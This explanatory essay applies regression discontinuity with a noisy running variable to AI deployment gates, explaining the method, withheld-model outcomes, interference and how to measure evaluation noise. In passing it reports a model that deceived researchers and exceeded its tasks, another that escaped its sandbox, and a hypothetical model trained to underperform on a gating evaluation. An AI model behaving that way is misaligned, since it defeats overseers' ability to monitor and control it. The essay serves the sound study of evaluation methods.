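# Regression discontinuity with a noisy running variable, applied to AI evaluations that gate deployment

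## Effects at a cutoff and scores with error

Regression discontinuity is a statistical method for estimating the effect of an action that a rule triggers at a cutoff on some score. It compares the outcomes of cases just above the cutoff with those of cases just below it. Economists and political scientists have applied it to scholarships, class sizes, welfare programmes and close elections. Some decisions about AI systems follow the same kind of rule. A developer runs an evaluation on a model, and a score at or above a set level triggers a response, such as withholding the model or adding safeguards before release. Such a rule is a *gate*, and the response it triggers is the *gate's action*. Evaluation scores vary from one run to the next, and this variation affects which models trigger the gate's action and what a comparison at the cutoff measures.

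### Comparing cases on either side of a cutoff

Cook's history of regression discontinuity, *Waiting for Life to Arrive*, dates the method's invention by the psychologist Donald Campbell to 1958. In 1960, Campbell and Donald Thistlethwaite published the first application, a study of whether winning a merit award changes what students go on to do. The award went to every student whose score on a qualifying test reached a threshold, and to nobody else. Comparing all winners with all losers would not have isolated the award's effect, because the winners had scored higher and would probably have gone further without it. But students who had just reached the threshold were much like those who had just missed it, so Thistlethwaite and Campbell attributed the gap between these two groups in later outcomes to the award. *Regression Discontinuity Designs in Economics* (Lee and Lemieux, 2010) lists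 career aspirations and enrolment in postgraduate programmes among those outcomes.

Regression discontinuity needs a score, a cutoff and a treatment (Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik, 2019, *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs*). Statisticians call the score the *running variable*. The treatment is the action under study, medical or not, which here is the gate's action.

Each case has two *potential outcomes*, Y(1) with the action and Y(0) without it. The effect of the action on that case is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody sees both outcomes, since a student, for example, either gets an award or does not, so the realistic target is an average effect over some group of cases.

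In a randomised experiment a coin toss supplies that average, because it leaves treated and untreated cases alike at every score. A cutoff rule has the opposite property. At any given score either every case gets the action or none does, so there is no score at which an analyst can compare the two. Something has to bridge the gap between the cases just below the cutoff, c, and the cases just above it. Hahn, Todd and van der Klaauw (2001), in *Identification and Estimation of Treatment Effects with a Regression-Discontinuity Design*, supplied the condition that does this. Write Z for the score, and E[Y(0) | Z = z] for the average of Y(0) among cases that score z. The condition is that E[Y(0) | Z = z] and E[Y(1) | Z = z] are both continuous in z at c. In words: if nobody got the action, average outcomes might rise or fall with the score, but they would not jump at the cutoff, and the same holds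 if everybody got it. Given some cases on both sides near c, it follows that

lim(z↓c) E[Y | Z = z] − lim(z↑c) E[Y | Z = z] = E[Y(1) | Z = c] − E[Y(0) | Z = c] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | Z = c].

The left-hand side is the jump in the average observed outcome at the cutoff. Every observed outcome above the cutoff is a Y(1), so by continuity the average tends to E[Y(1) | Z = c] as Z approaches c from above. Every observed outcome below it is a Y(0), so the average tends to E[Y(0) | Z = c] as Z approaches c from below. The difference between these limits is the *effect at the cutoff*.

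Continuity is a weaker assumption than random assignment. Lee and Lemieux imagine a lottery in which unemployed people who draw a high number get job-search help, and everyone gets a cash payment that shrinks smoothly as the number drawn rises. Larger payments let people search longer, so the chance of finding work soon rises with the number drawn, with or without the help. Comparing everyone above the cutoff with everyone below would therefore mix the effect of the help with that of the money. People just above and just below the cutoff receive nearly the same payment, so the jump in the chance of finding work there isolates the effect of the help. Cattaneo and Titiunik (2021), in *Regression Discontinuity Designs*, contrast the continuity assumption with a stricter "local randomization" framework, which assumes that the score does not affect potential outcomes within a window around the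 cutoff.

The condition fails if something else also changes at c. Leventer and Nevo (2024) point out that this happens often, because other policies start at the same threshold. If a model that scores 70 gets extra safeguards and its developer also restricts it to paying customers at that score, the jump in incidents measures the combined effect of both.

So far the design has been *sharp*, meaning that the probability of the action jumps from zero to one at the cutoff c. In a *fuzzy* design it jumps by less, for example because a safety committee waives the safeguards for some models above the cutoff and imposes them on some below. The jump in outcomes then understates the effect of the action, because crossing the cutoff changes the action for only some cases. To correct for this, analysts divide the jump in outcomes by the jump in the probability of the action. If crossing the cutoff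 raises the share of models with safeguards from 20% to 80% and lowers average incidents by 1.8, the estimated effect is −1.8/0.6 = −3. This estimate applies to the *compliers*, the cases that get the action if and only if they reach the cutoff. For this interpretation, Lee and Lemieux also assume that crossing the cutoff does not push any case away from the action and affects outcomes only through the action.

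In both designs the effect is "local" to the cutoff. *Evaluating the Effect of an Antidiscrimination Law using a Regression-Discontinuity Design*, a 1999 working paper by the same three economists, Hahn, Todd and Van der Klaauw, illustrates this limit. US federal antidiscrimination law covers firms with 15 or more employees, so a comparison around 15 can show what the law does to hiring only in firms of about that size. Applying the result to a firm of 500 requires assuming that the effect is the same at every size. Similarly, an estimate from a gate at 70 concerns models that score about 70, and applying it to models that score 90, or to a gate moved to 60, requires further assumptions.

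### True scores, noise and reliability

Nothing above required the score to measure anything accurately. The rule acts on the number it has, right or wrong. But a number that moves when someone repeats the measurement is a poor description of the case behind it, and the classical model of test scores in psychology separates the two parts:

Z = U + noise.

U is the *true score*, the average that the case would get over many independent repetitions of the test. The noise is the difference between the recorded score Z and U, and it averages zero for any given U. Eckles, Ignatiadis and colleagues (2020) set up their model this way in *Noise-Induced Randomization in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, with a student's ability or a patient's underlying blood count as U and the recorded measurement as Z.

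Here, "true" describes only the part of a score that stays the same across repeated runs. If some of an evaluation's questions leaked into a model's training data, every run overstates the model's ability, and the stable part of that overstatement belongs to U. Noise includes only what would change on another run, for instance because the questions were different or because the model, which picks its words partly at random, answered the same question differently.

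When noise is unrelated to the true score, the variances of the two parts add up to the variance of the observed score. *Reliability* is the share that true scores contribute:

r = var(U) / (var(U) + var(noise)).

The value of r ranges from 0, when all the variation in scores is noise, to 1, when none of it is. If the noise is independent between runs and equally large in each, r is also the correlation between the scores from two runs over the same cases. It depends on the population as well as the test. For example, noise with a standard deviation (SD) of 5 gives r = 0.8 in a group whose true scores have an SD of 10, but r = 0.5 in a group whose true scores have an SD of 5.

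For causal questions, it also matters whether the noise is *exogenous*, which Eckles and colleagues define as unrelated to the potential outcomes among cases with the same true score. If two students had equal ability but one was luckier in the questions, they would then do equally well later, on average, if both got the award or if neither did.

### Influence without exact control

Regression discontinuity relies on the two sides of a cutoff being alike. Lee (2008), in *Randomized experiments from non-random selection in U.S. House elections*, showed that the method can still work when people know about the cutoff and try to end up on the side they prefer, as when students study for an exam, candidates campaign, or developers tune their models.

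Lee objected that the continuity condition states what must be true for the jump to equal an effect, but does not identify anything an analyst could look for in the process that produced the scores. For example, little about a scholarship exam shows directly whether average potential outcomes are continuous in the mark. Lee replaced the condition with one on how each individual's score arises. The score has a predictable part, which may depend on ability, effort and any kind of scheming, and a chance part with a continuous distribution. Individuals can shift their whole distribution of possible scores up or down, but cannot decide which side of the cutoff their realised score lands on.

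The argument then takes one application of Bayes' rule. Take people of some type w, where the type covers everything about them that was settled before the exam. Their share among those who score exactly z is

P(w | Z = z) = f(z | w) P(w) / f(z),

where f(z | w) is the density of scores for that type and f(z) the density for everyone. If f(z | w) has no jump at c for any type, neither does f(z), and so neither does the share. Every type then makes up the same fraction of the cases a hair above the cutoff as of those a hair below. Potential outcomes depend on type, so their averages cannot jump either, and the continuity condition follows. Strong students may crowd the region around the pass mark, but they crowd both sides of it equally.

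Lee and Lemieux give an example where this fails. Half the questions on an exam are trivial and the pass mark is 50%, so students can fail only through careless mistakes. Able students know that a scholarship is at stake and check their work until they are certain to pass, while the others have never heard of the scholarship. Those who barely pass then come from both groups, but those who barely fail all come from the second, so the comparison is invalid. If the questions are hard enough that no amount of checking guarantees a pass, the able students still do better on average but can no longer choose their side of the cutoff. The comparison therefore depends on whether chance still affects the score after the last attempt to influence it. Lee makes the same point about vote-rigging: if fraud stops once officials have counted 90% of the ballots, the last 10% remain unpredictable and a close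 election can still go either way.

Analysts can test the condition by checking that neither characteristics fixed before the score nor the number of cases jumps at the cutoff. Lee checked such characteristics in elections to the US House of Representatives from 1946 to 1998, found districts on either side of a narrow result similar, and estimated that winning raised a party's chance of holding the seat next time by 40 to 45 percentage points. Caughey and Sekhon later looked at House elections from 1942 to 2008 and found that bare winners and bare losers differed markedly in characteristics that predate the vote. The earlier checks had used races some way from the cutoff and missed what happens in the very closest ones. Jim Snyder and his co-authors then searched for the same sorting in other elections, and the headline of The Monkey Cage's *Elections expert Jim Snyder sez* (2013) gives the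 verdict on regression discontinuity as "A-OK". Lee's theorem still holds, since nobody disputes the Bayes step. The dispute is over whether a particular group of people had only imprecise control, which has to be settled case by case.

Lee also concluded that the "local" effect at a cutoff can cover many types of people. If chance affects scores, all these types can land near the cutoff, and the jump averages their effects, weighting each type by its chance of landing there.

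### Notation and a running example

In a hypothetical example, a developer evaluates each new model for dangerous capabilities, and a score of 70 or more triggers extra safeguards. The outcome is incidents per million user sessions after release. True scores across models follow a normal distribution with mean 50 and SD 10, and a single run adds normal, exogenous noise with SD 5.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
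|---|---|---|
| U | true score | a model's average over many repeated evaluations |
| Z | gate score, which the decision-maker compared with the cutoff | the score from the official run |
| X | analyst's score, available to whoever estimates the effect | a rounded published figure, or an outsider's rerun |
| c | cutoff | 70 |
| Y | outcome | incidents per million sessions |

X and Z are often identical, but they can differ. Dong and Kolesár (2023), in *When Can We Ignore Measurement Error in the Running Variable?*, study cases where they do, such as when a rule uses exact date of birth but the researcher has only the year. Notation varies between papers. Dong and Kolesár write X* for the score used for the decision, while Lee uses V for the score and Z for its predictable part.

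For a model with true score u, the safeguards change the number of incidents by −4 − 0.3(u − 70). They prevent 4 incidents at u = 70, 7 at u = 80 and only 1 at u = 60. Below about u = 57 they add incidents, though a model with a true score that low has less than a 1% chance of triggering them.

Reliability is 100/(100 + 25) = 0.8, which is respectable, but the gate still misclassifies many models. Of 1,000 models, about 37 would score 70 or more, and about 20 of those would have true scores below 70. Another 6 models would have true scores above 70 but score below the cutoff.

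Suppose a developer wants to avoid the safeguards and trains a model to do slightly worse on the evaluation, which lowers its true score from 72 to 68. Its chance of triggering the safeguards drops from 66% to 34%. The developer has influenced the result, but the official run still decides whether the safeguards apply. A model with a true score of 65 is about 10% more likely to land in the half point below the cutoff than in the half point above it. For bands of a tenth of a point, the difference is 2%, and it keeps shrinking as the bands narrow. A developer that could repeat the run and report whichever score it liked would be like the students who check their answers until they are sure to pass.

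## What the gate decides, about what, and with what outcome

To estimate a gate's effect, an analyst must first specify six parts of the design: the unit that receives a score, the score, the cutoff, the action, the outcome, and the time window in which the outcome counts. The running example has the first five, with a model as the unit, but still needs a time window, such as the first 90 days after release.

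The decision-maker's rule sets the first four items, and the analyst usually chooses the outcome and the window. Scoring has to finish before the action starts, because otherwise the action could change the score. The outcome has to exist on both sides of the cutoff. Several real gates fail one of these two conditions.

### Four kinds of gate

The outcomes and windows in this table are examples of what an analyst might choose.

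| | Frontier model | Software version | Single request | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | a model at one stage of release | a fixed configuration of model, prompts and tools | a request, or a user's requests in one day | a model |
| Score | result of a capability evaluation | probability that the new version is worse than the old one | a classifier's rating of how harmful the request looks | arithmetic operations used in training |
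| Cutoff | usually a description in words | 0.5 for review, 0.8 for blocking | a number inside the developer's system | 10^25 operations |
| Action | extra safeguards, or withholding | human review, or blocking | refusal, or closer inspection | legal duties |
| Outcome | incidents across the developer's products | wrong answers that reach clients | whether the user obtains harmful help | serious incidents involving the model |
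| Window | 90 days from the decision | 30 days from the decision | the same day | first year on the market |

A frontier model passes several gates before it reaches customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. The analyst therefore has to name both the model and the stage, since OpenAI's staff may keep using a model that the company withholds from customers.

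Gates on software versions come closer to the textbook design, because they tend to use numbers. Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026), in *AGO AI Quality Gate*, describe one that an IT consulting firm uses for systems that answer questions from a client's documents. Its score is the regression risk,

ρ = P(p_B < p_A − 0.03 | test results),

where p_A and p_B are the rates at which the old and new versions pass test cases. In words, ρ is the probability that the new version's pass rate is more than 3 percentage points lower. By default, a ρ of 0.5 sends the version to manual review and a ρ of 0.8 blocks it. Some findings, such as a leak of personal data, stop a version at any value of ρ, so an analyst should drop versions with such findings from the comparison.

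Among the remaining versions, the cutoff at 0.5 decides whether a version is reviewed, so the design is sharp if the action of interest is the review. Consultants then decide what to do with the version, so the design is fuzzy if the action of interest is stopping the release. In that case, dividing the jump in outcomes at the cutoff by the jump in the probability of stopping a release would be risky, because reviewers may also fix faults in versions that they go on to release. Crossing the cutoff would then affect outcomes even when the release isn't stopped.

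Some gates apply several cutoffs at once. Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *EnterpriseVal*, report on a pilot in a global bank, where a system that drafted credit memos needed at least 70% citation precision and a hallucination rate of at most 5%. Citation precision is the share of cited passages that the citing paragraph actually uses, and the hallucination rate is the share of assertions that the permitted sources do not support. The best model scored 88% and 1.6%. An analyst studying the citation cutoff would compare systems at 69% and 71% among those that satisfy the hallucination rule, and would learn little from a system at 88% because it is so far from the cutoff.

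Ali and colleagues also propose that, where more is at stake, the gate should compare the cautious end of a confidence interval with the cutoff. A system with an estimated precision of 73% and a lower bound of 68% would then fail. The running variable is then the lower bound, since the decision-maker uses that number. Ali and colleagues define the unit as a frozen configuration, which includes the model, prompts, document search, tools, guardrails and human reviewers. Two deployments of one model with different reviewers are therefore two units, and any change to the configuration requires a new evaluation.

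Some gates decide on individual requests to a model, and there are far more requests than models. Anthropic, for example, uses classifiers on inputs and outputs to block content that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a related system for monitoring the company's own training runs and tests. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

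The score of the user's opening request can serve as the running variable, provided that the system acts on that score, because a pause can't change it. If the unit were a whole task and the running variable its highest token score, a pause would affect the running variable by ending the task before a higher score could occur.

Legal thresholds on training compute also create a fuzzy design, although they look the cleanest. Under the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Its developer then has to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The design is fuzzy because the developer may argue that its model poses no such risk, and the European Commission may designate models below the threshold. Developers also plan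 their training runs in advance, so they have close control over the compute used, while outsiders often have only estimates of it. The same model can face both a compute gate and a capability gate. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* depends on legal compute thresholds, while its older Preparedness Framework does not.

### How companies set their thresholds

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in 9 of 12 published company safety policies. These thresholds are rarely test scores.

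The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has four thresholds, all defined in words. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. One of these covers AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known types, and the other covers systems that could replace the rare experts needed to make novel types. A third concerns AI systems with enough access and autonomy to commit sabotage.

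The fourth threshold, on automated research, comes closest to a numerical rule. Anthropic will treat it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. No single evaluation run measures the company's costs or the pace of the field. Anthropic concedes that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

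OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open new ones. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that the framework gives no details of the evaluations.

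OpenAI applied the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in August 2026. A model can meet this threshold by, for example, finding unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and building working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company concluded from internal evaluations and expert assessments that it could not rule out this level for Astra, then an upcoming model. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and monitored the model for risky actions when it was used as an agent. OpenAI acted because it could not rule out the capability, a condition that a model meets well before anyone shows that it has the capability. An analyst who used the written threshold as the cutoff would therefore look for the jump in the wrong place.

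Later that month OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. This is a different kind of gate because someone has to judge an argument, which has no numerical distance from a cutoff.

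Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, a model reaches the threshold for cyber attacks if it helps attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues classify this as a threshold on outcomes, and OpenAI's cyber thresholds as thresholds on capabilities. They note that a model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. Anthropic has had no cyber threshold since February 2026.

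A threshold on expected harm creates a problem for regression discontinuity because the harm depends on how the developer releases the model. Anterola and colleagues represent this with a multiplier that equals 1 for public API access, is lower for restricted access, and can exceed 1 if anyone may download the model. If a developer estimates a harm of 100 under public API access and then restricts access with a multiplier of 0.3, the estimate falls to 30, so the gate's action has lowered the score that was supposed to trigger it. The developer can prevent this by scoring every model under the same release condition, such as public API access without extra safeguards.

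Until October 2024, Anthropic relied on evaluations it had specified in advance. It then replaced them with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, partly because its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve in advance. But when it revised the policy again in February 2026, it wrote that it had found "pre-set capability levels to be far more ambiguous than we anticipated" (Anthropic, 2026). Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but nobody could establish whether they had passed it.

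Biology was Anthropic's main example. Its models passed most of the tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they end. In doubtful cases, Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the policy was also revised because declaring a threshold crossed had become burdensome enough to discourage Anthropic from doing so.

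Quick tests that nearly every new model passes leave almost no cases below the cutoff, and slow tests finish too late to supply the gate score. A regression discontinuity design might still be usable if a company has an internal rule that a certain test score triggers a deeper investigation. The design would be fuzzy, because crossing that threshold would make safeguards more likely but not certain.

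### A limit measured by perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman proposed a gate for the AI industry. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would agree on limits to how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits would change as confidence in safety improved. Developers would use a model's perplexity alongside other tests to judge whether it had reached a limit. Altman and Brockman did not specify the exact threshold.

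Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If p_i is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token of a text before seeing it, then over n tokens

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p_i).

A model that gave every actual token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8. Better prediction lowers perplexity, so a gate based on it would trigger when the score falls to the cutoff. An analyst can reverse the sign to keep the usual convention that higher scores trigger the gate. Developers would also have to agree on which text to use and on a unit other than the token, because models divide text into tokens differently.

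Perplexity measures only part of what makes a model capable. Reinforcement learning, for instance, can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. A developer might also find ways to change its model's perplexity without changing what the model can do.

A score that tracks capability poorly makes a poor safety rule, since it delays some harmless models and lets some dangerous ones through. The jump in outcomes at the cutoff would still estimate the rule's effect, because the method only requires the score to determine which models are delayed. Gaming is a more serious problem for the estimate, since a developer that could set its model's perplexity precisely could choose which side of the cutoff the model falls on.

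### Outcomes of models that nobody releases

So far the gate has mostly triggered extra safeguards, but sometimes the developer withholds the model. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On September 28 it confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to reports relayed in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests.

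Imagine a developer that makes many such decisions with a numerical bar, and withholds every model whose misbehaviour score reaches c. Let the outcome be the number of incidents that the model causes among customers in the next 90 days. A withheld model has no customers, so Y(1) = 0 for every model, and the effect at the cutoff becomes

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | Z = c] = −E[Y(0) | Z = c].

If barely released models cause an average of 90 incidents each, the jump is −90. The analyst already knew that withheld models would have zero incidents, so the jump measures only the harm from barely released models and could be computed from them alone.

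Incidents per million sessions, the outcome in the running example, works even less well. A withheld model has no incidents and no sessions, so its rate is undefined. Medical statisticians face the same problem when some patients die during a study of quality of life.

An unreleased model can also cause harm. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. The model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Counting incidents from internal use would make the outcome measure more complete, but only incidents that occur after the deployment decision can be effects of it.

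The outcome should cover what customers use when a model is withheld. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna, which it had launched in September. One suitable measure is the number of incidents per million sessions across all the developer's models. The measurement window should start on the day of the decision, because a withheld model has no release date.

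The estimated effect of withholding a model can change sign depending on whether the analyst counts only that model's incidents or also those of the model used in its place. Suppose a new model would take over 10 million sessions from an older one and cause 9 incidents per million, or 90 in all. If the older model causes 6 per million, those sessions still produce 60 incidents, so withholding the new model prevents 30. If the older model causes 12 per million, withholding the new one adds 30. If some customers would move to another company's models, the analyst would need incident data from across the market, which are harder to collect.

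A different question is whether withholding a model leads its developer to build safer ones. The outcome could then be the next model's score on the same evaluation, which exists whether or not the developer released the first model.

### When one release changes another

Even with a sound outcome, writing it as Y(1) and Y(0) assumes that a model's outcome depends only on what the gate does to that model. Statisticians call a failure of this assumption *interference*. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that in September 2026 heavy use of GPT-6 Astra strained OpenAI's computing capacity, and the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan. One release therefore changed who could use OpenAI's other models on that plan. Safeguards can also spread beyond the model that prompted them. After concluding that Astra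 might have Critical capabilities, OpenAI applied its strictest security controls to Astra and to all other cyber-related work.

The estimate can still be valid under interference. Owusu and Avila Márquez (2026), in *Causal Identification under Interference*, show that the jump in a sharp design equals an average direct effect plus a bias. The direct effect is what the action does to a unit while the actions on all other units stay the same. The bias disappears if the distribution of other units' actions is continuous at the cutoff.

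The case of two models, a flagship and a sister model, shows why. Let m(d, s) be the flagship's average outcome at the cutoff, where d is 1 if the flagship has safeguards and 0 if not, and s is the same for the sister model. Let p₊ be the share of sister models with safeguards when the flagship scores just above the cutoff, and p₋ the share when it scores just below. If s is otherwise unrelated to the flagship's potential outcomes, the jump is

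p₋[m(1,1) − m(0,1)] + (1 − p₋)[m(1,0) − m(0,0)] + (p₊ − p₋)[m(1,1) − m(1,0)].

The first two terms average the direct effect over the sister's possible situations. The last term, the bias, is the change in the sister's chance of safeguards multiplied by the effect of those safeguards on the flagship, so it is zero if either factor is zero.

In the running example, the noise in one model's score is independent of the noise in another's. Knowing whether a flagship scored 69.9 or 70.1 therefore barely helps predict its sister's score, and p₊ equals p₋ as long as the developer applies the gate to each model separately. Owusu and Avila Márquez warn that this condition fails when capacity is limited or when one shock affects many assignments. They also simulated a job-placement programme with no cutoff and estimated its effect by weighting participants by the inverse of their probability of joining,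 and non-participants by the inverse of their probability of staying out. The true direct effect was 0.18, and the bias was zero when people joined independently, about 0.01 when whole postcodes joined together, and 0.158 under a strong regional shock.

Suppose an AI developer has limited capacity, with enough staff to run safeguards on only one model, and gives the flagship priority. The sister model gets no safeguards when the flagship crosses the cutoff, and gets them 40% of the time when the flagship falls just short. Safeguards lower a model's own incidents by 3 per million sessions, but they drive some abusive users to the other model and add 2 per million there. The jump in the flagship's incident rate at the cutoff is then −3 + (0 − 0.4) × 2 = −3.8, which overstates the direct effect of −3.

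Meanwhile, the sister model's incident rate rises by 2 per million because of the users who leave the flagship, and by another 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 because it loses its own safeguards. If the two models have equally many sessions, the incident rate across both changes by (−3.8 + 3.2)/2 = −0.3 per million. An analyst who looked only at the flagship would report a large benefit, even though the gate barely reduces incidents across all the developer's users.

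The analyst can capture that total by making the unit large enough to contain the models that affect each other. The unit would be a developer in a given quarter, the running variable would be the flagship's gate score, and the outcome would be incidents across all the developer's products. The jump would then include both the direct effect and the knock-on effects, but there would be far fewer units. Knock-on effects between companies would still cross from one unit to another, and containing them would require a unit as large as the whole market in a given quarter.

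The same fix works for smaller gates. When a classifier blocks a request, the user may reword it and try again, so the outcome of the second request depends on whether the first was blocked. Both attempts fall in one case if the unit is a user's whole day and the running variable is the score of the first request. The outcome is then whether the user has obtained harmful help by the end of the day. For software versions, clients are often natural units, because the version one client receives need not affect another client's users. Successive versions for the same client are harder to separate, because a version that passes the gate may become the baseline for the next. Ending the measurement window before the next release keeps the decision about that release from affecting the outcome.

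## Measuring the noise in an evaluation score

In the running example, a single official run adds noise with an SD of 5 points. For a real gate, the analyst has to estimate this SD, and the estimate depends on what would change if the developer repeated the evaluation. Four things can change: the questions, the model's answers to them, the software and computers that run the test, and the grader's verdicts.

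### The standard error of a pass rate

Suppose a model attempts each of n questions once, and its score is the share that it passes. If the evaluator drew the questions independently from a large pool, and the model would pass a share p of the whole pool on average, the SD of the score is

sqrt(p(1 − p)/n).

This is the *standard error* of the pass rate, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting next to every score. At a pass rate of 70%, the standard error is sqrt(0.21/84) = 0.05, or 5 points, with 84 questions, and 2.3 points with 400. Halving the error takes four times as many questions. Tests of AI agents, which work through a task in many steps with tools, are often small. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* lists three benchmarks with 66, 124 and 132 tasks, and three attempts at each task.

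The error also depends on the pass rate p. With 84 questions, it is 5.5 points at a pass rate of 50% and 3.3 points at 90%, so the constant SD of 5 in the running example is a simplification that is most accurate near the cutoff of 70.

The formula understates the standard error when questions come in groups. If several questions concern the same passage, a model that misreads it may fail them all. Miller found that accounting for the groups raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage.

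### Why reruns miss part of the error

Some questions are harder than others. If x is the model's probability of passing a given question, Miller's split of the variance becomes

p(1 − p)/n = var(x)/n + E[x(1 − x)]/n.

The first term comes from the draw of questions, since a lucky draw contains many that the model usually passes. The second comes from randomness in the answers, since a model with x = 0.6 on some question can pass it on one attempt and fail it on another. Suppose x has an SD of 0.3 across the questions in the 84-question test. Then var(x) = 0.09 and E[x(1 − x)] = 0.21 − 0.09 = 0.12. The question draw contributes an SD of 3.3 points and the answers contribute 3.8 points. The variances add, so the total SD is 5 points.

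Now suppose the developer gives the same 84 questions to every model. If the set happens to be easy, most models score higher. A rerun uses the same questions, so scores vary between runs by only 3.8 points. The error from the question draw remains, but it is the same in every run.

The size of the shared part depends on how similar the difficulty of each question is across models. If x has a correlation of 0.6 between models, the question draw shifts all scores together with an SD of 2.5 points and shifts each model's score separately with an SD of 2.1 points. The shared shift acts like a change in the cutoff. If the set adds 2.5 points to every score, a cutoff of 70 works like a cutoff of 67.5 on an average set. The separate shift persists across runs, because a model that happens to be good at these 84 questions will do well on them every time.

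The noise in a gate score therefore depends on the gate's procedure. If the gate draws new questions for each model, the noise has an SD of 5, as in the running example. If it uses a fixed set of questions, the SD is 3.8, and both question shifts are part of the true score U. Reliability rises from 0.80 to about 0.88, but the test is no better at measuring ability on questions outside the set.

The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the fixed questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). Confidence intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also account for variation in which questions are drawn. An analyst who used such an interval to estimate the noise in a gate with fixed questions would overstate that noise.

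### A repeat-run protocol

To separate the sources of noise, an evaluator has to vary each one independently and record the result for every question as well as the total. Models that score near the cutoff are a sensible choice because the noise changes with the pass rate. The table shows a design with n questions and K runs per model.

| Source | What to repeat | How to calculate its variance |
|---|---|---|
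| Answers | K runs on the same questions | variance across runs for each question, averaged over questions, divided by n |
| Questions | nothing more | variance of the question averages, minus 1/K of the average variance across runs, divided by n |
| Environment | several runs on each of several days | variance of the daily averages, minus the variance of totals within a day divided by the runs per day |
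| Grader | several gradings of each stored answer, by several graders | variance between gradings of one answer; variance of a model's average between graders, after subtracting each grader's general leniency |

If a grader marks each run only once, the first row mixes the grader's randomness with the model's. Regrading the stored answers separates the two.

The subtraction in the second row corrects for the noise in an average over a few runs. In the 84-question example with five runs, the question averages would have a variance of about 0.114. Subtracting 0.12/5 = 0.024 leaves the 0.09 that comes from real differences in difficulty. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) tested this correction on model comparisons using MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. With five answers per question, the uncorrected estimate of the question variance was off by about 70%, even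 with 2,000 resampled questions.

Wang also explains why the first row uses question-level results instead of the variance of the K total scores. Five runs give only five totals, which is a tiny sample. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, an estimate from the totals had about 500 times the variance of an estimate from the question-level results. The question-level method assumes that chance affects each question separately. That assumption fails if, for example, a slow server spoils many answers in one run, and the effect shows up only in the totals. If the totals vary much more than the question-level results predict, the evaluator should suspect a cause that affects whole runs.

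Each repeat must also generate a new response. When Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, first asked language models to grade the same answers several times, 99.8% of the repeated gradings were byte-for-byte identical because the service relaying the requests had stored the first response and was returning it again. If Anand hadn't noticed this, the conclusion would have been that the graders were perfectly consistent.

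A small pilot is often enough to plan the full evaluation. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimates the variance components from a pilot, then divides each by the number of questions, prompts, graders or runs averaged over in a proposed design. In the 84-question example, averaging four runs cuts the answer variance from 0.12/84 to 0.03/84 and the total SD from 5 to 3.8 points. More runs can't reduce the SD below 3.3 points, because the variance from the choice of questions remains. Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, because this changes the behaviour under test.

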